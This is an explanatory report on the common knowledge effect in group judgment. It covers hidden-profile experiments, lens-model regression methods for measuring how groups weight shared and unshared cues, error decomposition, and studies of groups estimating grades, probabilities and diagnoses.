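# The common knowledge effect in group numerical estimates

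## What the common knowledge effect is

Psychologists use the term "common knowledge effect" for the tendency of information that more members of a group know to influence the group's judgment more than equally informative facts that fewer members know. It can affect committees, juries and panels of forecasters, which often have to agree on one number, such as a grade, a sum of damages or the probability of an event, though their members seldom know exactly the same things. For example, three teachers might have to predict a student's grade in a course. All three have read the student's poor attendance record, but only one knows that the student did very well on an entrance test. If the two facts are equally informative, the group should give them equal weight, because the attendance record is still one record, however many people have read it. In practice, the attendance record will tend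 to pull the prediction further than the test score does.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They call information shared if every member of the group has it before the discussion starts, and unshared if only one member does. A fact that only one member had beforehand still counts as unshared after that member announces it. Papers on forecasting mostly call unshared information "private information". Much real evidence is known to more than one member but not all, which Stasser and Titus acknowledged, but they kept to the two extremes.

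Eight years later, Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, tested the hypothesis of that name, that an item of information influences a group's judgment more when more members hold it before the discussion. They had groups of three estimate students' grades, and the shared items had more influence. "Common knowledge" here means only what everyone in the group knew beforehand, which is how Stasser and Titus used the phrase in their 2003 look back at their own work. The effect doesn't depend on common knowledge in the game theorists' stricter sense, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

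### The student president experiment

The usual argument for group decisions is that members can pool what they know. Stasser and Titus doubted that groups actually do this, and began with a toy example. A group of three has to choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. The table shows four ways of distributing these eleven facts among the members. The last column is calculated by simple division.

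| Way of dealing the facts | Facts for A that each member sees | Facts for B that each member sees | Share in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets everything | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Some facts on both sides are unshared | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Three facts for A are unshared, all of B's are shared | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Six facts for A are unshared, all of B's are shared | 3 | 4 | 43% |

In the last row every member arrives preferring B, although the eleven facts together favour A. Telling each other everything could correct this, because each member would hear four new facts for A and none for B. Stasser and Titus called such a distribution "severely biased". It is now called a hidden profile, a distribution of evidence in which each member's share favours one answer but all the evidence together favours another.

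To see what groups do in that position, they ran a mock political caucus with 228 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four had to pick the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of sixteen facts, such as his hobbies, grade average and position on dormitory visiting hours. An earlier set of raters had judged how desirable and how important each fact was. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. A was therefore the best candidate in the limited sense that he had the most of what students said they wanted, but nobody could check whether he would have made a good president.

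In 18 groups, every member read all the facts about the candidates. In the other 39, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that everybody had and two that nobody else had. Everyone saw all four of A's bad points, but each member saw only two of his eight good ones. In 21 of these groups, everyone saw B's four good points, and each member saw only one of his four bad ones. In the remaining 18 of the 39, Stasser and Titus handled A in the same way but gave two members descriptions that leaned towards B and two members descriptions that leaned towards C, hoping that the resulting argument would bring out more facts.

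The instructions warned the students that other members might have information they lacked. Each student read the descriptions, marked a preference in private, handed the descriptions back and wrote down whatever they could remember. Then the groups went to separate rooms, talked, and decided. Afterwards, each student marked a preference in private again.

| | All facts shared | Unshared facts, lean towards B | Unshared facts, split between B and C |
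|---|---|---|---|
| Members preferring A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members preferring A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups choosing A | 83% | 24% | 12% |
| Members preferring B before discussion | 17% | 61% | 46% |
| Members preferring B after discussion | 11% | 75% | 47% |
| Groups choosing B | 11% | 71% | 53% |

Discussion made choices slightly worse. Of the 38 groups with unshared facts that reached a decision, seven chose A, even though the members of each group had the complete case for A between them. All seven had started with at least two members who favoured A. Groups in which B's supporters argued with C's supporters chose A slightly less often than groups that leaned towards B, though the difference was not significant.

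The groups mostly chose the candidate who had the most support at the start. A candidate backed by three of the four members won in 24 of 25 groups, and a candidate backed by two members, with one member supporting each rival, won in 13 of 16. The students' recall fits this pattern. In the groups with unshared facts, members recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most of them had already read those points. They did not recall a significantly greater share of his bad points, which they could have learned from each other.

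Stasser and Titus proposed a fair standard for judging the influence of unshared facts. If groups gave these facts the same weight as shared ones, then groups with the same total information should make the same choices however the facts were distributed. Their choices were very different. But a vote is only a rough measure of influence. A's eight good points may have counted for nothing, or for almost enough to change the result, and the group picks B in both cases. Between the groups that read everything and those that leaned towards B, support for A differed by 42 percentage points before the discussion and by 65 after it, so about two thirds of the final gap existed before anyone spoke.

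### When the answer is a number

In the third row of the toy example, each member sees five facts for A and four for B. Every member prefers A, and the group correctly chooses A, as would someone who held all eleven facts.

If the same group instead estimates the strength of the case for A, as the share of the facts in his favour, each member privately arrives at 56%. Unless they exchange facts, they have no reason to disagree, so the group reports 56%. The full-information estimate, which someone with all the members' evidence would reach by weighing it correctly, is 64%. The group's estimate is eight points too low because the three unshared facts have lost part of their influence. There is no hidden profile, since each member's evidence favours A, as the full evidence does. The group would elect A either way, so an election would not reveal the error.

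A fact can move a numerical estimate by two points or by ten, whereas one more fact in a candidate's favour usually doesn't change a vote. With an estimate, a researcher can therefore test whether a fact moves the answer further when three members know it than when one does. Gigone and Hastie's hypothesis, that a fact's influence rises with the number of members who know it, only really makes sense for an answer that can move by small amounts.

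Groups deciding on a number can also compromise. Nine of Stasser and Titus's groups began with two members for one candidate and two for another, and all nine ended up choosing one of the two because there was no candidate halfway between them. In *Shared Knowledge and Subgroup Influence During Decision-Making Discussions*, Larson, Sargis and Bauman (2004) asked groups of four to decide how much money to invest in each of two companies with new cholesterol drugs. They also distributed the information so that two members would lean one way and two the other, but these groups could compromise by splitting the money between the companies.

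This changes what happens to a fact that only one person knows. In a vote, the student who knows something good about A has to persuade the others, or the fact is lost. The teacher who knows about the entrance test gives a higher estimate than her colleagues, so if the three of them compromise on a number in between, her fact raises the group's estimate a bit, even if she never explains her reasoning. It raises the estimate by less than it should, because only one of the three estimates reflects it. When groups estimate numbers, unshared evidence is more often diluted than lost, and dilution is harder to notice because the final estimate looks reasonable to everyone.

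### Three claims under one name

Some writers use "common knowledge effect" differently from Gigone and Hastie. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, use it to mean that groups concentrate their discussion on information everyone already has, partly because more people can bring it up. *Experiments in Information Sharing* (2013) uses it to mean that information everyone holds influences the judgment more than information only some hold. Because so many of the experiments use hidden profiles, these two claims tend to come with a third, that groups miss the better answer.

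The other names in use add to the confusion. *Making better decisions in groups* calls the tendency to discuss shared information either "shared information bias" or "the hidden-profile effect". Myers (2018), in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, lists more of these labels and applies "common knowledge effect" to both the talk and the influence, but he treats hidden profiles separately because the effect can do harm without one. *What Everybody Knows*, a chapter of Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's book *Wiser*, calls hidden profiles a product of the effect. This holds only under the chapter's definition of a hidden profile as an accurate understanding that a group could reach but doesn't. If a hidden profile is a way of distributing evidence, it exists before discussion starts, and the effect can at most keep the group from reaching the right answer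 despite it.

The distinction between these claims matters because some can be true when others are false. Groups' failure to find the better answer is well documented. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found groups with a hidden profile eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. But too little discussion of unshared facts can't be the whole explanation. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people their own part of the information about some job candidates, then the written record of a discussion in which every fact had come out. When their own part was misleading, most of them still missed the right candidate, even though they had all the facts and no group was there to pressure them.

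In Córdova and colleagues' results, what groups discussed was less closely tied to what they decided than the shared name suggests. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Of the 46 groups that worked unaided, 15 agreed on the correct candidate. The rest had help from a language model that summed up the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing the right answer. When the model wrote to each member privately, groups repeated shared facts about half as often as unaided groups did, but they mentioned hardly more unshared facts about the correct candidate (1.9 on average, against 1.7). When it wrote to the whole group, they mentioned 2.3, and the drop in repetition fell just short of significance. With each version, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, although the repetition results alone would have suggested that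 the private version would do better. The two versions did not differ significantly in repetition or in unshared facts mentioned, so the contrast between them should be treated with caution.

Myers tested influence separately in two experiments. In the first, 117 students in groups of three chose between two options. Each student earned money if the group chose correctly, and also if it chose the option that student had been given a reason to favour, so the members' interests partly conflicted. Two items of information helped to predict the correct option. Everyone had the second item in some groups, and only one member had it in others. Myers compared how much that item influenced the group's choice in each case. In neither experiment did he find evidence that it had less influence when only one member held it. He concluded that conflicting interests can weaken the effect. That may be so,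 but the first experiment had only 39 groups spread over three conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The comparison itself is the right one for the effect in Gigone and Hastie's sense, which is how this report uses the term from here on. It measures how the group's conclusion changes when more or fewer members hold the same item of information. It doesn't require counting who mentioned what, or that the group get anything wrong.

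## How the lens model measures which evidence a group used

If three teachers agree that a student will get 78 out of 100, we can't tell from that estimate how much the attendance record and the entrance test each influenced it. Asking the teachers may not settle the question, since the members of Gigone and Hastie's groups were not aware that the common knowledge effect had influenced their use of information. But if the teachers estimate grades for fifty students, their estimates will follow some facts more closely than others. If, among students with equally good attendance, those with high test scores get estimates two points higher on average than those with low scores, then a high score adds about two points to the teachers' estimates, even if they believe they weighed it differently.

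The lens model is a statistical description that systematically compares how the evidence relates to the truth with how a judge uses the evidence. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits the psychologist Fritz Heider with the original idea and Egon Brunswik with developing it, at first for research on visual perception. Someone who judges the size of a distant object cannot observe that size directly and has to infer it from cues such as the image on the retina. A teacher who predicts a grade also has to infer it from cues. A cue here means one item of evidence about a case, such as a student's attendance.

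Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond pioneered the use of the model for clinical judgments, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). In a study Hammond published in 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in step with the scores and 0 that they had no linear relation to them.

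### Two regressions and one equation

A lens model study needs many cases, each with the same few cues, a judgment and, if the researcher wants to measure accuracy, the true value. The researcher then runs two regressions, each of which finds the weights that best predict a set of numbers from the cues. The first predicts the actual grades and estimates how much each cue should count. The second predicts the teacher's estimates, and its weights are her cue weights, or how far her estimate moves when one cue changes and the others stay the same.

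With two cues, and invented numbers, the results might be:

actual grade = 70 + 6 × attendance + 6 × test + leftover

teacher's estimate = 72 + 6 × attendance + 2 × test + leftover

Attendance and test are each 1 if good and 0 if poor. The leftover is the part of a grade or an estimate that the weighted cues don't account for. This teacher gives attendance the right weight but gives the test a third of the right weight.

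The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, links these two regressions to the teacher's accuracy:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

All five terms are correlations.

| Term | Correlation between | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| r_a, achievement | the judge's estimates and the truth | accuracy |
| R_e, predictability | the truth and the predictions of the truth regression | how well the cues can predict the truth |
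| R_s, consistency | the judge's estimates and the predictions of the judge regression | how steadily the judge applies the same weights |
| G, matching | the predictions of the two regressions | how well the judge's weights suit the task |
| C | the two sets of leftovers | what the judge gets right that the weighted cues miss |

The equation follows from regression, which splits each grade into a part that the cues predict and a leftover that is uncorrelated with the cues, and splits each estimate the same way. The estimates can therefore correlate with the grades only if the predicted parts are correlated with each other or the leftovers are. If the researcher rescales grades and estimates to have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²). Multiplying the two standard deviations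 in each pair by the pair's correlation, G for the predicted parts and C for the leftovers, gives the two terms of the equation.

Suppose R_e is 0.7, R_s is 0.9, G is 0.8 and C is 0. Achievement is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. If the judge applied the same imperfect weights with perfect consistency, achievement would rise to 0.56. With perfect weights but the original inconsistency, it would be 0.63. With perfect weights and perfect consistency, it would be 0.70, the most that these cues allow in a linear model. A judge can exceed that limit only through C, for example by noticing something about the student that the researcher left out of the regressions. If C were 0.3 and the other values were as first given, the second term of the equation would add about 0.09 and bring achievement to 0.60.

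These values are ordinary. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 task settings from 78 papers and found an average achievement of 0.55, with G at 0.81, R_e at 0.79, R_s at 0.80 and C at 0.05. They calculated that achievement would have averaged 0.64 if a formula had applied each judge's own weights consistently. They left out studies of aggregate judgments, so their averages describe individuals, not groups. A smaller review of 29 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found an average achievement of 0.42.

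### A group as the judge

The equation can also be applied to a group's judgments. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, describes a version of the lens model that adds two stages before the group combines its members' judgments: the members form their own judgments and then revise them. Researchers can observe the members' initial judgments and the group's final one. Gigone and Hastie had each of three members estimate a student's grade alone, then had the three agree on a grade. This gives the researcher four sets of estimates for each group, one from each member before discussion and one from the consensus, and the same regression can be run on each set.

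Each column gets its own cue weights, R_s, G and r_a, so the researcher can see where a group's advantage over its members comes from. The group may weight the cues better, which would raise G. It may also just be more consistent, because one teacher's lapse on a particular student counts for less in a group of three. That would raise R_s, and the group would beat its members without using the evidence better. Either change would raise r_a, so r_a alone can't distinguish them.

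To test for the common knowledge effect, the researcher has to vary who holds a cue. If all three teachers always saw the attendance record and only one ever saw the test score, a heavier weight on attendance might simply mean that teachers trust attendance more. So the test score has to go to all three teachers for some students and to one teacher for others. The regression for the consensus then looks like this, with any other cues added in the same way:

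group's estimate = a + b × test + c × holders + d × (test × holders) + leftover

Here "holders" is 1 if all three teachers had the score and 0 if only one did. The weight of the test is b when one teacher had it and b + d when all three had it. The product of the test score and "holders" is the interaction, and its coefficient d is the common knowledge effect. If d is zero, the score affects the group's estimate equally however many members had it.

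Suppose that when one teacher has the score, the group's estimates average 75 for low scorers and 77 for high scorers, and that when all three have it, they average 73 and 79. Then b is 2 and d is 4. Sharing the score raises the estimates for high scorers by 2 points and lowers those for low scorers by 2, so with equal numbers of each, the estimates average 76 in both conditions. A researcher who only checked whether groups gave higher grades when everyone had the score would find no difference.

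This test does not use the actual grades, so it works for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but d does not measure error. In the example, the group moves its estimate two points for an unshared score and six for a shared one. If a high score should move the estimate six points, the group is wrong only when the score is unshared. If it should move the estimate four points, the group is off by two points in both conditions, underreacting to the unshared score and overreacting to the shared one. The researcher needs the truth regression to tell which is the case.

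### Whether discussion did anything further

A compromise between private estimates gives an unshared fact less weight than a shared one even if nobody discusses it, so a positive d does not show that anything went wrong in the conversation. If each teacher who sees a high test score raises her estimate by the full six points and the others make no adjustment, the estimate of a group that settles on the average rises by six points when all three teachers have the score and by two when only one does.

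To test whether discussion added anything, the researcher includes the members' prediscussion judgments in the regression, either separately or as an average, and looks at d again. The new d shows whether the number of members who held the score still matters among groups whose members started from the same private estimates. The table gives some possible results, assuming the consensus otherwise follows the members' average point for point.

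| | Rise for a high score held by one member | Rise for a high score held by all | d before adding members' judgments | d after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus equals the members' average | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Discussion discounts the unshared score further | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Discussion recovers part of the unshared score | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Statisticians call this a test of mediation. If d falls to about zero, the data fit the view that the number of members holding a piece of evidence affects the group only through what members thought before discussion. Gigone and Hastie reported this pattern in 1993. If d stays positive, discussion strengthened the effect, and if it turns negative, discussion helped members use some of their unshared evidence.

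A d of zero in this test suggests only that discussion didn't change how the weight of a cue depends on the number of people who held it. Discussion could still have lowered every estimate by five points or handed the decision to the most confident teacher. A small study could also miss a small remaining effect. Noise in the private estimates usually makes d too large. If the written estimates poorly record what the members thought when they sat down to talk, the regression will give them too little weight and leave part of the common knowledge effect in d, so discussion will appear to have added something when it hadn't.

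### Why a correlation is not enough

Four years after their first experiment, Gigone and Hastie (1997), in *Proper Analysis of the Accuracy of Group Judgments*, complained that research on group accuracy used methods that were varied, hard to compare and often substandard. Much depends on what a researcher counts as accurate. The r_a in the lens model equation is a correlation, and a correlation ignores two kinds of mistake: being too high or too low across the board, and spreading the estimates too widely or too narrowly. They urged researchers to start from the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between estimates and truth, and to split it into parts:

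mean squared error = (m_J − m_Y)² + (s_J − s_Y)² + 2·s_J·s_Y·(1 − r)

The m's are the averages of the judgments (J) and of the true values (Y), the s's are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them, which is the lens model's r_a. The split is exact, and *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a machine learning paper, gives a short proof. Each error is the difference between the two averages plus the difference between the judgment's and the true value's deviations from their own averages. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the squared difference in averages plus s_J² + s_Y² − 2·r·s_J·s_Y, because the cross term sums to zero. Rearranging the last three terms gives the formula.

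Suppose four students get grades of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and three groups estimate them in advance.

| Group's estimates | Correlation with grades | Error from the average | Error from the spread | Error from imperfect correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90, 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 72, 74, 76, 78 | 1.00 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 64, 66, 84, 86 | 0.93 | 0 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 16 |

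The group in the bottom row is the worst of the three by correlation, but it misses each grade by only four points. The group in the top row misses each grade by ten points, and the group in the middle row misses the weakest and strongest students' grades by twelve. Reviews of this literature often rank a group against its own members. A 1982 review cited by Gigone and Hastie found that groups tend to perform about as well as their second-best member, but which member is second-best can depend on the measure.

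The two measures disagree in real data too. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, had 109 people predict how many runs a pitcher allowed in each of 25 baseball games, once from two cues and once from the same two plus a third that was nearly useless. With the third cue, the predictions' average absolute error fell slightly, from 1.95 runs to 1.83, but their correlation with the true results got slightly worse. The differences are small, but a researcher's conclusion about whether the extra cue helped would depend on which measure they used.

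Correlation is a particularly poor measure of the common knowledge effect. If a group underweights all its evidence by the same proportion, its estimates bunch around the average, as in the middle row of the table, but the correlation doesn't change. If it underweights only the unshared evidence, the correlation falls, but by surprisingly little. Suppose a group gives attendance six points and the test two when both should get six. If the two cues vary equally and independently, G is still 0.89. The group has given the test only a third of its proper weight, but its achievement falls by only about a tenth, other things being equal.

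For a given correlation r between a group's estimates and the grades, the mean squared error is smallest when the standard deviation of the estimates, s_J, equals r times the standard deviation of the grades, s_Y. The estimates should therefore vary as much as the grades only when the correlation is perfect. If the grades have a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation is 0.5, matching the spread of the grades gives a mean squared error of 100, while halving the spread of the estimates gives 75. A group with weak evidence is right to stay close to the average, so the researcher has to check whether its estimates are more bunched than its evidence justifies.

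### Where the method runs out

Regression needs many comparable cases. With five cues and only six students, some set of weights will normally reproduce any teacher's estimates perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't show how she made them. The judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection made 88 judgments each on average, and the middle half of the studies had between 25 and 91 per judge. A group that discussed each student for five minutes would need more than seven hours to get through 88. Researchers can give each group fewer cases and pool the groups, but then they estimate an average set of weights that may not describe any particular group. Regression is impossible for a question that comes up only once, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because there is only one case.

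Correlated cues cause a different problem. If students with good attendance always had good test scores, weights of six and two would produce the same estimates as weights of two and six, or four and four, and no amount of data would be enough to tell them apart. Real cues are rarely that strongly correlated, but the stronger the correlation, the more uncertain the separate weights become. Correlations between cues can also affect G more than the judge's weights do, as Hall and Oppenheimer point out. If only the test predicts grades and its correlation with attendance is 0.9, a teacher who looks only at attendance still has a G of 0.9.

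An experimenter can avoid this by making up students whose attendance and test scores are unrelated. In the research Karelaia and Hogarth collected, 62% of the laboratory studies used unrelated cues, and none of the field studies did. Unrelated cues make the weights clearer, but they also make the task less like the work of real teachers and forecasters. People may rely on the relationship between cues, since a teacher without the test score can partly guess it from the attendance record.

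Even a precise weight does not show how a judge reasoned. Hall and Oppenheimer call a regression model of a judge a "paramorphic representation", an old term meaning that the model can reproduce the judgments without reproducing the process behind them. For example, a teacher might add eight points to a grade for a good test score when attendance is poor and ignore the test when attendance is good. If half the students at each test score have poor attendance, a simple regression will give the test a weight of four points, although she never adds four points to anyone's grade. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when judges combine cues in ways like this, the importance of a single cue may be hard or impossible to assess.

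A regression weight likewise doesn't show how a group reached its estimate. A weight of two points for an unshared test score could mean that the teacher who had it kept quiet and the group averaged three private estimates, or that she read the score out and the other two thought she was overrating it. To find out which happened, a researcher has to listen to the discussion.

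## Experiments on groups that estimated grades and probabilities

### Grades in a psychology course

In the experiment by Gigone and Hastie that gave the effect its name, groups of three worked from short descriptions of students in a course. Myers (2009), in *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation*, identifies the course as introductory psychology. Before the discussion, all three members received some items of information, and only one member received each of the others.

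Items that all three members held influenced the group's grade more than items fewer members held, but the difference disappeared once Gigone and Hastie controlled for the members' own earlier estimates. They concluded that information affected the group's grade through those private estimates. Noise in the estimates would normally have left some of the effect behind, so the fact that they detected none is stronger evidence for their conclusion. The members were unaware of the effect and had no obvious reason to correct for it.

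Other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from this result than the regressions support. Rothmund and colleagues (2011) cite it as evidence that groups give little weight to what they discuss and concentrate on negotiating how much each member's initial preference should count. The groups may have done that, but the regressions would look the same if they had averaged their members' initial estimates without much negotiation. Myers (2009) attributes the effect partly to the extra discussion that shared information gets. That is harder to reconcile with the result, because if extra discussion had given shared items more influence, they should have kept some advantage after the adjustment for private estimates.

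Myers also objects that Gigone and Hastie assumed all the members wanted to give each student the correct grade, when some may have wanted to grade generously and others strictly. If only one generous member knew about a student's poor attendance, she might choose not to mention it, and the researchers would mistake her deliberate silence for the common knowledge effect.

This could explain why discussion had so little influence, but the common knowledge effect doesn't depend on members withholding information. A member who keeps the attendance record to herself has still read it, and it probably lowers her private estimate. Generous grading doesn't by itself change a cue's weight either, because a teacher who adds five points to every grade still has the same gap between her estimates for good and poor attenders.

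### No more accurate than the average

Gigone and Hastie's groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' judgments. Matching that average is a better performance than matching the accuracy of the average member. Suppose a student's grade is 80 and three teachers estimate 70, 78 and 95. They miss by 10, 2 and 15 points, or 9 on average. The average of their estimates is 81, which misses by one. A group that settled on 81 would do much better than its average member, and here even better than its best one, even if no one learned anything from the discussion.

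Sunstein (2005), in the law review article *Group Judgments*, uses both standards. He summarises Gigone and Hastie's 1997 review as finding that groups are about as accurate as the mean of their members' judgments and less accurate than their most accurate member. He also reports that on numerical estimates, such as the number of beans in a jar or the length of lines, groups do not differ significantly from average individuals. Both findings can be true when members tend to err in the same direction. If the teachers had estimated 70, 72 and 74, their mean estimate would be off by eight points, and the teachers would also be off by eight points on average. Sunstein mentions one exception, which he calls atypical, in which groups estimated the populations of American cities as well as their most accurate member did.

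Gigone and Hastie later built a simulation model of group judgment, in 1996, based on the lens model. A simulation can show that an explanation would produce the pattern in the data, but testing whether facts help the group once someone has mentioned them requires an experiment that tracks what groups discuss.

### Thirty-six dropouts

In *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy* (1999), Lavery, Franz and colleagues asked 39 groups of three to judge how likely each of 36 invented high school dropouts was to eventually return to school. Each group had nine pieces of information about each dropout. The researchers gave some of these to every member and divided the rest among the three.

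For some dropouts, the information each member had pointed towards the right answer. For others it pointed away from it, which made the case a hidden profile. Because the dropouts were fictional and had no real outcomes to check, Lavery and colleagues measured accuracy against the optimal judgment from all nine pieces of information (the full-information estimate). This tested how well groups used the evidence, not whether the evidence predicted what real dropouts would do.

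A hypothetical example shows why discussion should help. Suppose three facts make a dropout less likely to return and six make a return more likely. All nine are equally informative, and the right estimate is the share of facts that are favourable. Every group member knows the three unfavourable facts, but each knows only two of the six favourable ones.

| What the members know when they estimate | Estimates of the three members | Average | Distance from the full-information estimate |
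|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they started with | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 27 points |
| One member has announced her two facts | 40%, 57%, 57% | 51% | 15 points |
| All three have announced their facts | 67%, 67%, 67% | 67% | 0 points |

If members used what they heard in this way, groups that discussed more unshared information would come closer to the right answer on hidden profiles. Lavery and colleagues found no such relation. Members' accuracy before the discussion seemed to determine the group's accuracy. The researchers concluded that the vital role of discussion was to combine members' preferences into a group judgment, not to exchange information.

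This agrees with Gigone and Hastie's result and extends it. Their groups might have made no use of unshared facts because nobody mentioned them. Lavery and colleagues compared groups by how much unshared information they discussed, and found that discussing more of it was not associated with better judgments.

There are less damning explanations, though. The researchers controlled who held which facts, but not how much each group discussed them. Groups may have talked longest about the cases they found most confusing, and the difficulty of those cases would then hide any benefit from the discussion. Or all the groups may have discussed the facts about equally, leaving too little variation to reveal a relation. The number of cases may also have mattered. At three minutes each, 36 cases would take almost two hours, and a group that has to work quickly has a good reason to settle on a number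 in the middle.

### Choices that discussion improved

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had reached a different conclusion about choices. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half evenly among them so that the correct choice wouldn't be obvious to anyone beforehand.

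As in other experiments, groups spent more of their discussion on shared information. The quality of their decisions depended on members' initial preferences and on how much unshared information they discussed, but not on how much shared information they discussed. Winquist and Larson therefore proposed that the distribution of information affects a group in two ways, through its members' initial preferences and through what they discuss. In the dropout experiment, it seemed to affect groups only through initial preferences.

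Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, observed the second route among professionals. They had teams of three physicians diagnose two hypothetical medical cases. They gave some of the information about each case to the whole team and divided the rest among the members. The teams were more likely to bring up shared information, and they brought it up earlier, but bringing up unshared information, unlike bringing up shared information, made their diagnoses more accurate overall.

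Larson and colleagues also studied what happened to information after someone mentioned it. Team leaders asked more questions and repeated more shared information than the other members did. Over time, they also became more likely than the others to repeat unshared information. Repetition affected the bias in the diagnoses but not their accuracy, so the first mention of an unshared fact was what helped these teams.

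| | The group's answer | Cases per group | Relation between discussing unshared information and a better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavery and colleagues | How likely a dropout is to return | 36 | None on hidden profiles |
| Winquist and Larson | One of two professors | 1 | Positive |
| Larson and colleagues | A diagnosis | 2 | Positive |

In Gigone and Hastie's own choice experiment, run in 1997, discussion also sometimes did more than pass on the members' starting positions. Some groups overturned a majority that had begun with the wrong answer, which they could not have done by only counting initial votes.

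### Whether the kind of answer explains the difference

Discussion might work for choices but fail for numbers. Two physicians who disagree about a diagnosis can't settle on a midpoint, as they could with numbers, so at least one of them has to change her mind for them to agree, and a new fact gives her a reason to.

But the same amount of learning can look different depending on how a researcher scores it. Suppose all the evidence together supports one professor at 70%, and a group starts at 48%. If discussion moves the group to 53%, its choice changes from wrong to right, but its estimate improves by only five points and is still 17 points off. If another group moves from 30% to 45%, its estimate improves by 15 points but its choice is still wrong. Discussion will therefore look most useful for choices when groups start close to 50%.

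The experiments also differ in too many other ways to show that the kind of answer caused their different results. The groups that benefited from unshared information considered one or two cases, while the others considered 36. The physicians also had years of training that could help them recognise an important symptom when a colleague mentioned it, and people are unlikely to have comparable training for judging an invented dropout. None of these experiments tested the effect of the kind of answer directly by giving some groups a choice and others a scale for the same set of facts. James Larson was an author of all three studies in the table, so the comparison is not between rival laboratories.

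Whether a member can show the others that an answer is right may matter more. Sunstein reports that groups tend to converge on the truth when it has some support at the start and the task has a demonstrably correct answer, as in logic. It is hard to demonstrate that a dropout has a 67% chance of returning to school rather than 55%. A diagnosis may be easier to defend, because a colleague can point to a symptom that the rival diagnosis doesn't explain.

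The right choice can also be hard to demonstrate, and groups do poorly on many choices of this kind. In a 1938 study that Sunstein describes, 1,200 people answered true-or-false questions on subjects such as art, geography and politics, first alone and then in groups of four to six. Groups moved towards the majority in 79% of cases when most members had started with the right answer, and in 56% when most had started with the wrong one. The groups ended up right 66% of the time, against 62% for individuals. Having to choose between two answers evidently wasn't enough to make these groups good at using what their members knew.

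### Looking for numbers that discussion improves

More than twenty years after the grading experiment, Hastie tried to find numerical questions on which discussion would help. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016), a draft with data analysis still under way, describes an experiment in which roughly 300 University of Chicago students answered up to ten questions in teams of three. Most of the answers were numbers, such as the height of the world's tallest building or the number of stations on Chicago's elevated railway. The researchers chose most of the questions because they expected teammates to know different things about them. Their best example was the railway question, since students who ride different lines know different parts of the answer.

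Everyone answered each question three times. In a third of the teams, members worked alone throughout. In another third, they saw each other's estimates after each round, and in the rest they also saw each other's reasons. Members of these last teams were asked specifically for insights that their teammates were unlikely to have had, which pushed them towards the information that groups usually neglect.

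Teammates' estimates moved closer together when they saw each other's numbers, and closer still when they also saw the reasons. Teams had smaller average errors than individuals on every question, but accuracy did not differ consistently among the three team conditions. Teams with feedback seemed to do better than those without on seven of the ten questions (the same draft also gives the count as six), but the differences among the three conditions were significant on only three questions. Gains also appeared on questions where the researchers had expected none, and they concluded that they had failed to identify which questions benefit from discussion.

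Even the more encouraging results need care. For the tallest building, Hastie and colleagues report a significant difference in how the three kinds of team changed over the rounds, but their test statistic (an F of 1.90 with 2 and 85 degrees of freedom) is well below the roughly 3.1 needed for significance. Their measure of error also gives very heavy weight to extreme overestimates. A guess that the tallest building is zero feet high scores an error of 1, while a guess of 80,000 feet scores 28.4. A team could therefore reduce its average error a lot if just one member dropped an absurd answer, and seeing the others' numbers might be enough to prompt that.

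The students' reasons suggest why swapping them didn't reliably help. One question gave the percentage of Americans aged 65 and over in 1900 (4.1%) and asked for the percentage in 2013. One student reasoned that the population had nearly tripled, so he or she multiplied 4.1 by three and got 12.3. That was very close to the true figure of 13.1%, but population growth doesn't by itself raise the percentage of old people. A teammate who spotted the mistake and rejected the answer could easily have ended up with a worse one.

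Something similar happened in a team that Hastie and colleagues offer as an example of effective discussion. One member thought the railway had six lines with 25 stops each, which makes 150 stations, only five more than the correct 145. A teammate pointed out that the railway has eight lines. The first member then noted that many stations serve several lines, so the total should be lower. This was true and relevant, but it pointed away from the right answer because the errors in the original estimate had nearly cancelled out.

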